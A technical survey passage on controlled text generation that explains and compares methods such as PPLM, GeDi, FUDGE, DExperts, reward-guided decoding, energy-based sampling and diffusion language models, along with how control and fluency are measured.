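| Version | On topic | Right sentiment | Fluency, topic test (1–5) | Fluency, sentiment test (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.60 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.68 | 3.65 |
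| Gradient updates | 46.9% | 39.6% | 3.39 | 2.79 |
| Gradient updates, best of several | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.52 | 3.29 |

The updates made a large difference to topic control, because GPT-2 rarely drifts onto a topic such as space by chance, and picking the best of a few texts doesn't help if none of them is on topic. For sentiment, picking the best of several unmodified texts worked about as well as the updates and didn't reduce fluency. The samples also show what happens when the updates are too strong. GPT-2 continued "The chicken" with a dish that was "wonderfully moist, perfectly delicious, superbly fresh" when steered toward positive sentiment, and with "The chickenpox epidemic" when steered toward negative sentiment.

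PPLM could also steer away from an attribute by following the gradient in the opposite direction. Strings of text designed to provoke racist output made GPT-2 produce toxic text 63.6% of the time, and PPLM cut this to 4.6%. The effect was less consistent on ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group. Toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

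All those passes through the network make PPLM very slow. The GeDi paper, which introduced a faster method, reports that PPLM took 3.1 seconds per token with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), compared with 0.06 seconds for the model alone.

### GeDi: comparing two predictions

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score every candidate at once. Their attribute model is a small language model trained with control codes, like CTRL, but they do not use it to write the text. At each step they run it twice on the text so far, once with the code for the wanted attribute and once with the code for its opposite. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and Bayes' rule turns the two sets of probabilities into a classification:

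$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\, P(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{\alpha/t}}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\, P(x_{1:t} \mid c')^{\alpha/t}}$$

Here c is the wanted code, c′ runs over both codes, and α is a learned scale. If we ignore the exponent and assume the text so far is neutral, a word like "wonderful", with a probability of 0.06 under the positive code and 0.02 under the negative one, makes the probability of a positive text 0.06/0.08, or 75%. The system multiplies GPT-2's probability for each token by the probability of the wanted code, raised to a power that sets the strength of control. It then removes many of the tokens that make the wanted code unlikely.

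In principle, this method does produce a forecast. In training, the small model received the label of the complete text from the first token onwards, so it learned which openings tend to lead to positive texts. But the forecast depends on the assumption that the text will continue like the training data, and GPT-2 may continue it quite differently. If each of 100 tokens is just 5% more likely under the positive code, the odds multiply to about 131 to 1, so tiny differences would push the classifier's probability close to 1. The exponent α/t keeps the probability moderate by dividing by the length t, although this departs from Bayes' rule.

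The comparison also removes much of the unwanted subject matter that control codes and prefixes bring. A model trained on film reviews makes "cinematic" likely under both codes, so the word scores near 50% and gains no advantage. Krause and colleagues had people rate continuations of book chapters. When their review-trained model wrote positive text by itself, raters thought 61% of it resembled movie reviews. When the same model only guided GPT-2 XL, the figure was 2%, about the same as for GPT-2 XL alone.

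On a positivity scale from 1 to 5, unguided text scored 3.18. Steering towards positive sentiment raised the score to 3.65 with GeDi and 3.53 with PPLM, while steering towards negative sentiment lowered it to 1.98 with GeDi and 2.62 with PPLM. In a separate test, GeDi reduced the average toxicity rating from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, with no loss of linguistic quality. Ratings of topic relevance rose sharply, for example from 1.31 to 3.81 out of 5 for sports. A GeDi model trained on only four news topics could steer towards others, such as "space" or "history", when given just the word, but this worked less well with long prompts.

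Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, about 1.6 times as long as GPT-2 XL alone and over 30 times faster than PPLM.

### FUDGE: predicting the finished text

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) followed Bayes' rule most closely. It trained a classifier to predict from the beginning of a text whether the complete text would have the desired attribute. Each training text was cut off at every possible point, and each resulting opening was given the label of the complete text. If a positive review begins "I was sure I would hate this film", those words become a training example labelled "positive". If many reviews with similar openings turn out negative, the classifier learns to give such an opening a low but not negligible probability of leading to a positive review.

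At each step, FUDGE takes the language model's 200 most probable tokens, runs the classifier on each, multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's probability, and rescales the results. The classifier is an LSTM, an older and lighter network than the transformer. FUDGE needs only the language model's output probabilities, so a developer can switch to a better language model without retraining the classifier, as long as the new model uses the same tokens.

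Forecasting matters most in verse, where the system has to prepare a rhyme in advance. Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 Medium the first lines of Shakespeare's closing couplets and asked for a second line that had ten syllables in the right rhythm, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE predicted each of these three properties with a separate classifier and added up the log-probabilities. To rhyme with "fear", it wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." The word "clear" would have fitted earlier, but "pretty" moved it to the tenth syllable, where the rhyme had to be.

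FUDGE met all three requirements in 44% of its lines. GPT-2 and PPLM never did, and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task did in 21%. The automatic checker used for these results passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines, mainly because it missed older pronunciations and loose rhymes. A grammar classifier gave FUDGE an average score of 0.44, down from 0.52 for GPT-2.

For topics, the classifier predicts whether words from a list will appear later in the text. FUDGE can therefore choose words outside the list that lead towards the topic, such as a "mysterious ship" that later lands on Earth. Human raters found 74% of FUDGE's texts on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE's slightly more fluent (4.16 against 4.05 out of 5). The gains were much smaller when Yang and Klein used FUDGE to make translations from Spanish more formal. The average formality score rose from 0.45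 to 0.51, and the translations became slightly more accurate. Rewriting the translations with a separate style-transfer model raised formality to 0.96 but lost much of the original meaning.

Yang and Klein kept the strength at 1, as Bayes' rule requires, and noted that raising it would be easy but unprincipled. They also said that FUDGE cannot guarantee the attribute, because the classifier is only approximate and the system considers only 200 candidates for each next token.

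### DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the classifier altogether. They fine-tuned two language models, an "expert" on text with the wanted attribute and an "anti-expert" on text with its opposite, and combined all three models' scores before the softmax:

$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\right)$$

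Here z_t holds the scores of the original model, z_t⁺ those of the expert and z_t⁻ those of the anti-expert. This multiplies each token's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, before rescaling. If the anti-expert assigns a token three times the probability that the expert does, then at α = 2 the token's probability drops by a factor of nine before rescaling. The difference between the two models can reflect signs of toxicity that a list of bad words would miss. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", a model trained on toxic comments gives "her" a higher probability than "his", so the system lowers the probability of "her".

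DExperts doesn't explicitly predict whether the text will have the wanted attribute, but its ratio P⁺/P⁻ implies a prediction. By Bayes' rule, the ratio measures how much a token changes the odds that the text has the attribute. DExperts therefore multiplies by odds where FUDGE multiplies by a probability, which makes its steering stronger. In the soup example, the chances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 correspond to odds of 9, 1/9 and 1. Even at α = 1, "wonderful" gets a probability of 0.77, compared with 0.39 under Bayes' rule at w = 1. DExperts also keeps steering strongly when the text almost certainly has the attribute, because a rise from 98% to 99% is small as a probability but roughly doubles the odds. To limit the damage, DExperts discards all tokens to which the original model gives a low probability before the experts reweight the rest.

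Liu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations for each. The second column of the table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic, according to Perspective API, a commercial classifier that tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities. The third column gives the text's perplexity, measured with GPT-2 XL (lower is better). They ran PPLM on only a tenth of the prompts because it was so slow.

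| Method | Toxic at least once in 25 | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation of up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small experts | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.33 |

Small experts (124 million parameters each) controlled toxicity as well as large ones, though the text was less fluent. Training on only about 650 toxic comments took around three minutes and was enough to match GeDi. The method also worked on Ada, a version of GPT-3, even though OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of only the top 100 tokens. It reduced Ada's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

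Human raters compared single continuations and saw a smaller difference. They judged DExperts less toxic about 10 percentage points more often than they judged GPT-2 less toxic. This is consistent with the table, which gives the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, GPT-2's 52% would correspond to about 3% per continuation and DExperts' 12.8% to about 0.5%, so most pairs would contain nothing toxic.

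Reversing a prompt's sentiment was harder than setting the sentiment after a neutral prompt. DExperts produced positive text 94.5% of the time from neutral prompts, but only 36.4% of the time from prompts after which all of GPT-2's continuations had been negative. On those negative prompts, GeDi scored 26.8% and PPLM 8.7%. Subtracting a negative anti-expert without adding a positive expert scored 4.4%, so steering away from one attribute doesn't reliably produce its opposite.

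Raising α increased control over sentiment but made the text less fluent. Liu and colleagues stopped at 3.2, beyond which they lost more fluency for each gain in sentiment control. A fixed α also applies the same strength at every step, although only some words need steering. *How to Control Sentiment in Text Generation* (Lorandi and Belz, 2023) describes a method from Yuxuan Gu's group that compares the model's own tendency with the target at each step, then amplifies or suppresses the attribute signal accordingly.

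### From attributes to rewards

From 2023, researchers increasingly replaced the attribute model with a reward model, a network that gives a response a score for overall quality. Its training data are pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. The standard loss is −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where r is the score and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. Developers normally use reward models to train a language model. In reward-guided decoding the language model stays fixed and the reward changes its choice of tokens:

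$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \beta\, r(x, y_{\le t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response and π the language model. Applying softmax to these scores gives a formula of the same form as the one from Bayes' rule, with e^r replacing the attribute probability and β replacing the strength w.

The problem with half-written text was worse in ARGS, which applied a reward model trained on complete responses to partial ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model may give partial responses any score, because its training doesn't depend on those scores. In the extreme case, it gives every partial response a zero and the complete response its full reward, so it provides no guidance until the last token.

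Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, shows that this happens in practice. Seven ordinary reward models picked the better of two complete responses 84% to 94% of the time. Given only the first half of each response, they were right 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Nikulkov's remedy is to penalize the difference between the score at each token and the final score. Averaged over many responses, the penalty is smallest when the score of a fragment equals the expected final score:

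$$r(x, y_{\le k}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) \mid x, y_{\le k} \,\right]$$

With this training, accuracy at the halfway point rose to 88.9% for the largest model, but only to 57.6% for one of the smallest. Nikulkov used these models for evaluation and for training language models, but not for guided decoding, which needs the same kind of forecast.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) trains a small GPT-2 to predict the final score from every prefix, much as FUDGE does. The GPT-2 reads only from left to right, so it can reuse its earlier computation and process just the new token. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) connects this approach with reinforcement learning, where a "value function" estimates the reward still to come. FUDGE's classifier can serve as the value function if it is trained on samples from the language model it will guide.

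### What a fragment is worth

Researchers disagree about whether to predict the expected reward. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fragment should instead get the score of its best possible ending, and that its value should not depend on the language model that the method is meant to improve. In the paper's example, one opening leads half the time to a response worth 6 and half the time to one worth −6, while another always leads to a response worth 4. The expected values are 0 and 4, so a system that relies on them chooses the second opening and can never reach the best response. Under the paper's proposal, the first opening would score 6.

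They also found a flaw in the remedy they had proposed a year earlier, which treated every prefix of a winning response as better than the matching prefix of a losing one. With this method, a good opening can get a low score just because more of its continuations in the dataset are bad than good.

The best-ending rule isn't always right either. In both papers, the guidance is meant to imitate a language model trained with the same reward, which would give each complete response a probability proportional to π(y) e^{βr(y)}. The exact value of a fragment under this target is

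$$V = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[ e^{\beta r} \right]$$

where the average covers the language model's own endings. In the example, with β = 1, the risky opening is worth 5.3 and beats the safe one. With β = 0.1 it is worth only 1.7 and loses. Weak guidance can't keep the text away from the bad ending later on, so the average matters more. With strong guidance the best ending matters more.

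### Guiding larger models

Generation also became slow again, because a reward model that scores one candidate at a time has to run once for every candidate. Rashid and colleagues' 2025 design scores all possible next tokens in a single run, as GeDi's small model did. On a summarization task, this cut the average generation time from 19.4 to 2.99 seconds.

Another approach uses a small language model as the reward model and treats its log-probabilities as rewards, so every token gets a score. The earlier system GenARM introduced this design, and *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend it to several goals at once. For example, a user could weight helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3, and change the weights without retraining.

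DExperts' subtraction is useful for more than controlling attributes. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) takes the scores of a small instruction-tuned model, subtracts those of its untuned version, and adds the difference to the scores of a large untuned model. The large model then behaves much as if it had been tuned. This works even on GPT-3.5, whose interface gave scores for only the top five tokens. The models had to share a vocabulary until *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removed that restriction by combining predictions for single bytes, the units in which computers store text. A tuned and an untuned model with one billion parameters each could then steer Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different company. The combination consistently outperformed both the large untuned model and the small tuned one.

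The expert can be the language model itself with a different prompt. *PREADD* (2023) computes each token's log-probability with and without an instruction in front of the text, and multiplies the difference by a chosen strength. A multiplier above 1 exaggerates the instruction's effect, and a negative one makes the kind of text the instruction asks for less likely. Negative multipliers are useful because telling a model not to write a certain kind of text often fails. *SyRuP* (2026) applies the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. It adds two signals to the model's scores: a learned reward for following the system prompt, and the difference that the system prompt makes to the model's predictions. Like DExperts, it chooses only among tokens that are already plausible under the model.

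Someone still has to choose the strength of the reweighting. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) replaces part of this manual tuning with a calculation that sets the balance between a reward for quality and a penalty for unsafe text. Any of the usual decoding methods can use the resulting score.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes a method by Pynadath and Zhang that uses gradients, as PPLM does, but needs less computation. The gradients pick a "bias token" for each position, and the system uses that token to adjust the next-token scores without changing the stored activations. *FastGuide* (2026) applies reward guidance to diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. Recomputing the guidance after every token is slow, so FastGuide reuses each guidance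 calculation for several tokens and refreshes only the language model's own predictions in between.

Other recent methods no longer score single tokens. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) points out, for models that describe images, that a fragment ending mid-word can get a low score just because it is incomplete. Its method writes several longer continuations, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there, but it can't undo a poor early choice. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many partial texts in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. One version looks ahead so that its weights for partial texts match the correct probabilities for complete ones. It also lets the system revise tokens it has already written.

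## From 2021: searching for a whole text that satisfies the constraints

A system that writes from left to right never revises a word, so an early choice can leave it with no good way to meet a later requirement. Word-by-word reweighting reduces this risk by forecasting, but the forecasts are often wrong. From 2021, researchers therefore tried searching over whole texts. Their systems start with a complete draft, sometimes just random words, and revise any part of it until it meets the requirements.

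*Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (Kumar, Malmi and colleagues, 2021) introduced MuCoCO, an early attempt to search for a text that satisfies several constraints. The system adjusts all the words of a sentence together.

### Scoring a text with an energy function

Most of these methods use an energy function, which adds up penalties over the complete text. Lower energy means a better text, and the energy determines how probable the text should be:

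$$E(Y) = \sum_i \lambda_i E_i(Y), \qquad p(Y) = \frac{e^{-E(Y)}}{Z}$$

Each E_i is a penalty, λ_i is its weight, and Z is the sum of e^{-E} over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. One penalty is usually for poor fluency, such as −log p_LM(Y), where p_LM is the language model's probability. If the only other penalty is −log p(a | Y) for an attribute a, and both weights are 1, then p(Y) is proportional to p_LM(Y) p(a | Y). This is Bayes' rule again, but the classifier now scores a finished text, so it doesn't have to predict how a partial one will turn out.

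Suppose only three texts are possible and the text must contain the word "ice". The keyword penalty is 1 if the word is missing and 0 if it is present. The probabilities in the second column are invented.

| Text | Language model | Keyword weight 2 | Keyword weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road was closed. | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| The road was covered in ice. | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| The road ice was. | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

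At a weight of 5, the first text has an energy of 0.11 + 5 = 5.11 and the second has 2.41 + 0 = 2.41, which makes the second about 15 times as probable. The ungrammatical text's probability can never exceed 10%, however high the weight, because both texts with "ice" have the same keyword penalty. With a classifier penalty, however, a high enough weight will favor any garbled string that the classifier rates slightly higher than a good sentence.

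A computer cannot calculate Z, because it would have to sum over far too many possible texts, but Z cancels in the ratio of two texts' probabilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods use this fact. They make a long series of random changes to a text, under rules meant to ensure that, in the long run, each possible text appears in proportion to p(Y).

### Mix and Match: proposing one word at a time

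*Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) took its fluency penalty from BERT, a transformer that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, and its attribute penalty from an ordinary classifier. For rewriting tasks, it added a penalty for each token that differed from the original.

At each step the system hides one token, draws a replacement from BERT's predictions, and accepts the new text Y′ with probability

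$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{e^{-E(Y')}\, q(Y \mid Y')}{e^{-E(Y)}\, q(Y' \mid Y)}\right)$$

where q(Y′ | Y) is the probability of proposing the change from Y to Y′. If the change lowers the energy from 6 to 5, the energies contribute a factor of about 2.7. If BERT is also four times as likely to propose the new word as the old one, the result is 2.7/4, and the system accepts the change 68% of the time. This correction stops BERT's favorite words from appearing more often than the energy allows. The system sometimes accepts a worse text too, which helps it escape from a draft that no single change would improve.

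The method was good at light edits. One version reversed the sentiment of Yelp reviews 82.9% of the time, according to a separate classifier, and changed an average of 1.8 tokens per sentence. Two earlier systems that regenerated the sentence succeeded about 80% of the time and changed about four tokens. Another task was to make characters in stories more active. The method turned "mary needed new shoes" into "mary got new shoes", but also turned "whitney is going to fail her test" into "whitney is set to get her test".

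When the system continued a prompt, people judged its text more fluent than PPLM's in 62.9% of comparisons at 20 tokens, but in only 46.7% at 50. At 20 tokens, the classifier inside the energy function labelled 96.3% of texts as having the intended sentiment, while a separate classifier did so for only 65.9%. Generating a 20-token text took 8 seconds, compared with 0.4 for FUDGE and 16 for PPLM.

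### COLD and MuCoLa: gradient steps with noise

Random proposals are inefficient because most changes make a text worse. A gradient would show which changes lower the energy, but it needs quantities that can vary gradually, and there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog". Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, therefore gave each position a score for every token in the vocabulary, so that a position could be 60% "cat" and 40% "dog". The language model receives the corresponding blend of word vectors. The system then updates all positions together:

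$$\tilde{y} \leftarrow \tilde{y} - \eta\, \nabla E(\tilde{y}) + \epsilon$$

Here ỹ is the blended text, η is the step size and ε is random noise. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. The noise makes COLD explore different texts instead of settling on the nearest acceptable one, and COLD gradually reduces the noise over 2,000 steps. To get back to real words, COLD goes through the positions in order and chooses the highest-scoring token from those to which GPT-2 assigns a high probability there. For some tasks, it adds the required words to the candidates.

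Qin and colleagues tested COLD on tasks that depend on what comes later. In one, the system had to write the sentence between the beginning and end of a short story. Raters gave COLD 2.96 out of 5 for overall coherence, against 2.70 for GPT-2 when it saw only the beginning. In a keyword test, COLD included 94.5% of the required words and NeuroLogic, a search method designed for keywords, included 91.0%, but COLD's fluency rating was lower (2.07 against 2.53 out of 3). In a third task, rewriting a story's ending, COLD took 33.6 seconds per sample with GPT-2 XL and 22.7 with GPT-2 Medium. Mix and Match took 33.5 seconds with a model about the size of GPT-2 Medium.

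*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced MuCoLa, which applies the noisy gradient steps to word vectors instead of vocabulary scores. These vectors are much shorter, so MuCoLa could handle texts of up to 500 tokens, while a version with vocabulary scores ran out of memory beyond 20. After each step, MuCoLa moves every vector to the nearest real word. Without this correction, most low-energy results were garbled.

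MuCoLa also replaces fixed weights with thresholds, an idea it takes from MuCoCO. Fixed weights are hard to choose because the penalties have different scales. A classifier's log-probability penalty can grow without limit, for example, while a similarity score usually stays between 0 and 1. Instead, a user can require the probability of toxicity to be below 0.01:

$$E(Y) = -\log P(Y) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\bigl(f_i(Y) - \epsilon_i\bigr)$$

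P is the language model's probability, f_i measures how badly the text violates requirement i, and ε_i is the threshold for f_i. The system raises λ_i while the text violates the requirement and lowers it towards zero once the text complies, after which only fluency matters.

On the 10,000 prompts used to test DExperts, MuCoLa produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 8.8% of prompts, compared with 11.8% for DExperts. Its perplexity was 29.9, compared with 38.2 for DExperts and 25.5 for GPT-2. But texts of 50 tokens often ended in repeated phrases, and MuCoLa failed about 90% of the time when the researchers asked for a positive text containing a typically negative word, or the reverse. It was also 15 to 20 times slower than left-to-right generation, and the user had to fix the length in advance.

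### Why the search was slow and the text awkward

*BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) compares these methods on sentiment and introduces its own, which returns to writing from left to right. The method adds an adjustable number to each token's score at each position, writes a complete text, measures its energy, and uses the gradient to improve those numbers before writing again. Human judges chose the most fluent text and assessed whether each text had the right sentiment.

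| Method | Tokens per second | Right sentiment, separate classifier | Right sentiment, people | Judged most fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 2.04 | 55.1% | not tested | not tested |
| MuCoLa | 0.80 | 86.6% | 65.0% | 10.0% |
| Mix and Match | 1.62 | 85.0% | 33.9% | 15.6% |
| BOLT | 13.79 | 80.1% | 56.7% | 74.4% |

Classifier and human judgments differ most for Mix and Match, so even a separate classifier can be unreliable for evaluating text that a search has optimized. MuCoLa continued "The chicken" with "is a perfect, and very, very, very, very". BOLT's text read better, but the method still needed careful tuning of its penalty weights and produced less fluent text when it had to include several keywords.

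In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) attributed part of the problem to the gap between continuous vectors and discrete words. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny movement, but the next real word may be far away. COLD also measures energy for blends of words that are not texts. Du and colleagues tested both methods on a toy language with two words, where every probability can be calculated exactly. COLD settled on probabilities very different from the intended ones. MuCoLa came close at some step sizes but never matched them.

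They then used gradients only to propose real words, and accepted or rejected each one using the same rule as Mix and Match. For restaurant reviews about a given type of food, their best version succeeded 99% of the time with a perplexity of 5.17, close to the 5.10 of GPT-2 without control. FUDGE succeeded only 30% of the time, and MuCoLa's perplexity was 33.09. The test covered only 140 sentences per method, but it suggests that the poor text came partly from faulty sampling and not only from the energy function.

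*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) shows that a method can always include a required keyword and still score poorly on fluency. In its keyword test, COLD and MuCoLa had perfect success rates but perplexities of 242 and 475, while the paper's own method succeeded 99.0% of the time with a perplexity of 23. Such figures vary greatly between tests, and Liu and colleagues had measured perplexities of 16 for COLD and 125 for MuCoLa on a similar task. Like BOLT, Pynadath and Zhang's method returns to generating text from left to right, and it produced 23.2 tokens per second compared with BOLT's 9.5. Later work on sequential Monte Carlo sampling under a grammar also generates text from left to right.

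### Diffusion-LM: removing noise under a classifier's guidance

COLD and MuCoLa apply their search to a model that learned from ordinary text. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, instead trained a model to work with half-formed text from the start. Diffusion-LM has 80 million parameters. During training, the software adds more and more random noise to the word vectors of a sentence, and the model learns to recover the originals:

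$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \lVert f_\theta(x_t, t) - x_0 \rVert^2$$

Here x_0 holds the clean vectors, x_t the vectors after t rounds of noise, and f_θ is the model's estimate of the clean ones. The full training loss has further terms for turning vectors into words. To generate text, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The final vectors may not match any word exactly, so at each step the system can replace each estimated vector with that of the nearest word.

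A classifier trained on the noisy vectors provides control. After each denoising step, the system makes three gradient updates to increase

$$\lambda \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) + \log p(c \mid x_{t-1})$$

The first term keeps the text fluent, and the second favors text that meets the condition c. Early steps can shape the whole sentence, while later steps determine individual words.

Li and colleagues compared the model with FUDGE and with versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned for each task, mostly on restaurant reviews. The table gives control scores out of 100. A text's length counts as correct if it is within two words of the target.

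| Requirement | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2, best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a given fact | 69.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| Follow a sequence of word types | 27.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Follow a full grammatical structure | 17.9 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| Put a given kind of phrase at a given place | 54.2 | 93.8 | 54.4 |
| Length | 46.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Diffusion-LM's advantage over FUDGE was greatest for grammatical structure, where one early mistake can lead FUDGE's classifier to rate every continuation as unlikely to succeed. In one example, Diffusion-LM made a phrase one word too long but then left out a conjunction, so the later phrases still fell in the right places. When a sentence had to both mention a fact and follow a grammatical structure, Diffusion-LM scored 69.8 on the fact and 74.8 on the structure, against 61.7 and 15.4 for FUDGE. Diffusion-LM's text was less fluent, however.

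But left-to-right models did as well on some tasks when trained for them. Fine-tuned GPT-2 matched Diffusion-LM at controlling length. Li and colleagues also trained a left-to-right model to fill in the middle sentence of a story, using stories reordered so that the ending came before the middle. Human evaluators' scores for this model (0.39) and Diffusion-LM (0.37) did not differ significantly.

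Diffusion-LM was also worse than left-to-right models at predicting text in general, and it generated text 7 times more slowly, even after the researchers cut the number of steps from 2,000 to 200. It was still 60 times faster than PPLM.

### Large diffusion language models

*Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, follows the line from these early systems to large models that carry out general instructions. Many of the newer ones, such as LLaDA, fill in blanks instead of removing numerical noise. Training hides a random share t of the tokens, and the model learns to predict them from those still visible:

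$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \text{blank}]\; \log P(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

The sum covers only the hidden tokens, and dividing by t makes up for there being fewer of them when t is small.

This design lacks the continuous vectors that made Diffusion-LM easy to steer with gradients, but it lets a user put fixed text anywhere and have the model fill the gaps. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation*, used this to get JSON from LLaDA. They wrote the brackets and field names into the output and left blanks for the values, which the model had to extract from short biographies. The structure was nearly perfect after 8 steps. It is unclear how much the template helped, because the paper describes LLaDA's scores without it as "consistently below 65%" but also gives a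 maximum above 87%.

Much of that structure was correct because the researchers had supplied it, but the values were less reliable. When the template had too many blanks, the model tended to invent material to fill them. The share of fields containing unsupported information rose from 40.4% without a template to 46.5% with one. Telling the model to put "null" in unneeded blanks lowered this to 34.0%. Extra steps did not reliably improve the content.

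These results compare different ways of using LLaDA, so they don't show whether it produces better JSON than a left-to-right model. The evidence for an advantage in length and grammar comes from Diffusion-LM, a tiny model by current standards, and mostly from restaurant reviews. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by training both kinds on the same data with the same amount of computation. But its models have only 123 to 163 million parameters, and it assesses the quality of their text only qualitatively. None of this shows that a large diffusion model is easier to steer towards a tone or topic than a left-to-right model of similar ability.

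The two approaches are also converging. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) presents a single model that can write either from left to right or by diffusion. Generating text in an arbitrary order may not require diffusion, since *Autoregressive Models Rival Diffusion Models at ANY-ORDER Generation* (2026) reports that models writing one token after another can compete with diffusion models at this task.

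## How control was measured from 2019, and what a common re-test found

Most of the scores in the last three sections come from the systems' developers, who picked their own prompts, classifiers and fluency measures. When Lorandi and Belz surveyed sentiment control in 2023, they found six systems whose developers had used the same prompts, but the results were still not comparable because the classifiers and the reported measures differed. Some papers gave the share of all outputs with the right sentiment, some gave a figure only for positive text, and others averaged a classifier's probability for "positive".

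The same two researchers later ran twelve systems themselves under shared conditions, in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. The reliability of their results depends partly on the measures, which have known gaps in what they detect.

### Measures of control

The usual score is control effectiveness, the share of outputs to which a classifier gives the requested label:

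$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{\text{outputs that receive the requested label}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

If a system writes 50 texts meant to be positive and 50 meant to be negative, and the classifier agrees on 45 of the positive ones and 35 of the negative ones, its control effectiveness is 80%. A system that ignored the request would score about 50%. For example, a system that wrote only positive texts would satisfy all the positive requests but none of the negative ones.

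The classifier's own mistakes affect the score. One classifier in the re-test was trained on Yelp reviews. Lorandi and Belz checked it on real reviews and found that it recognised about 98% of the negative ones but only 73% of the positive ones. A flawless system that wrote equal numbers of each would have scored about 86%.

For keywords, a program can count matches:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{requested keywords found in the text}}{\text{requested keywords}}$$

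If the keywords are "router", "Linux", "keyboard" and "server", the text "Two routers and a server" has a coverage of 1/4 by exact matching. Reducing words to their dictionary forms first raises it to 2/4. Some papers count a text as a success if it contains any of the keywords, and others only if it contains all of them. This text would score 100% under the first rule and 0% under the second. None of these counts measures whether the words make sense in context.

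When a human-written reference text exists, as in translation or data-to-text generation, researchers often measure word overlap. The best-known measure, BLEU, is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where p_n is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for outputs that are too short. Take the reference "Leeds will be wet on Tuesday". The output "Leeds will be dry on Tuesday" shares five of its six words and three of its five word pairs. "Expect rain in Leeds on Tuesday" shares only three words and one pair, so the wrong forecast gets the better marks. Overlap also penalises a rewrite for changing what it was supposed to change. Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026), in *SENSESHIFT*, avoided it for this reason when they measured how well a new sentence fitted its surroundings.

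Human raters can judge what these programs miss, but they are expensive, so the samples are small. To test DExperts for toxicity, Liu and colleagues used 120 of their 10,000 prompts, which gave 960 pairs of texts, and three people compared each pair. Papers usually report the average rating, which hides disagreement. Ratings of 4, 7 and 10 have the same average as three ratings of 7.

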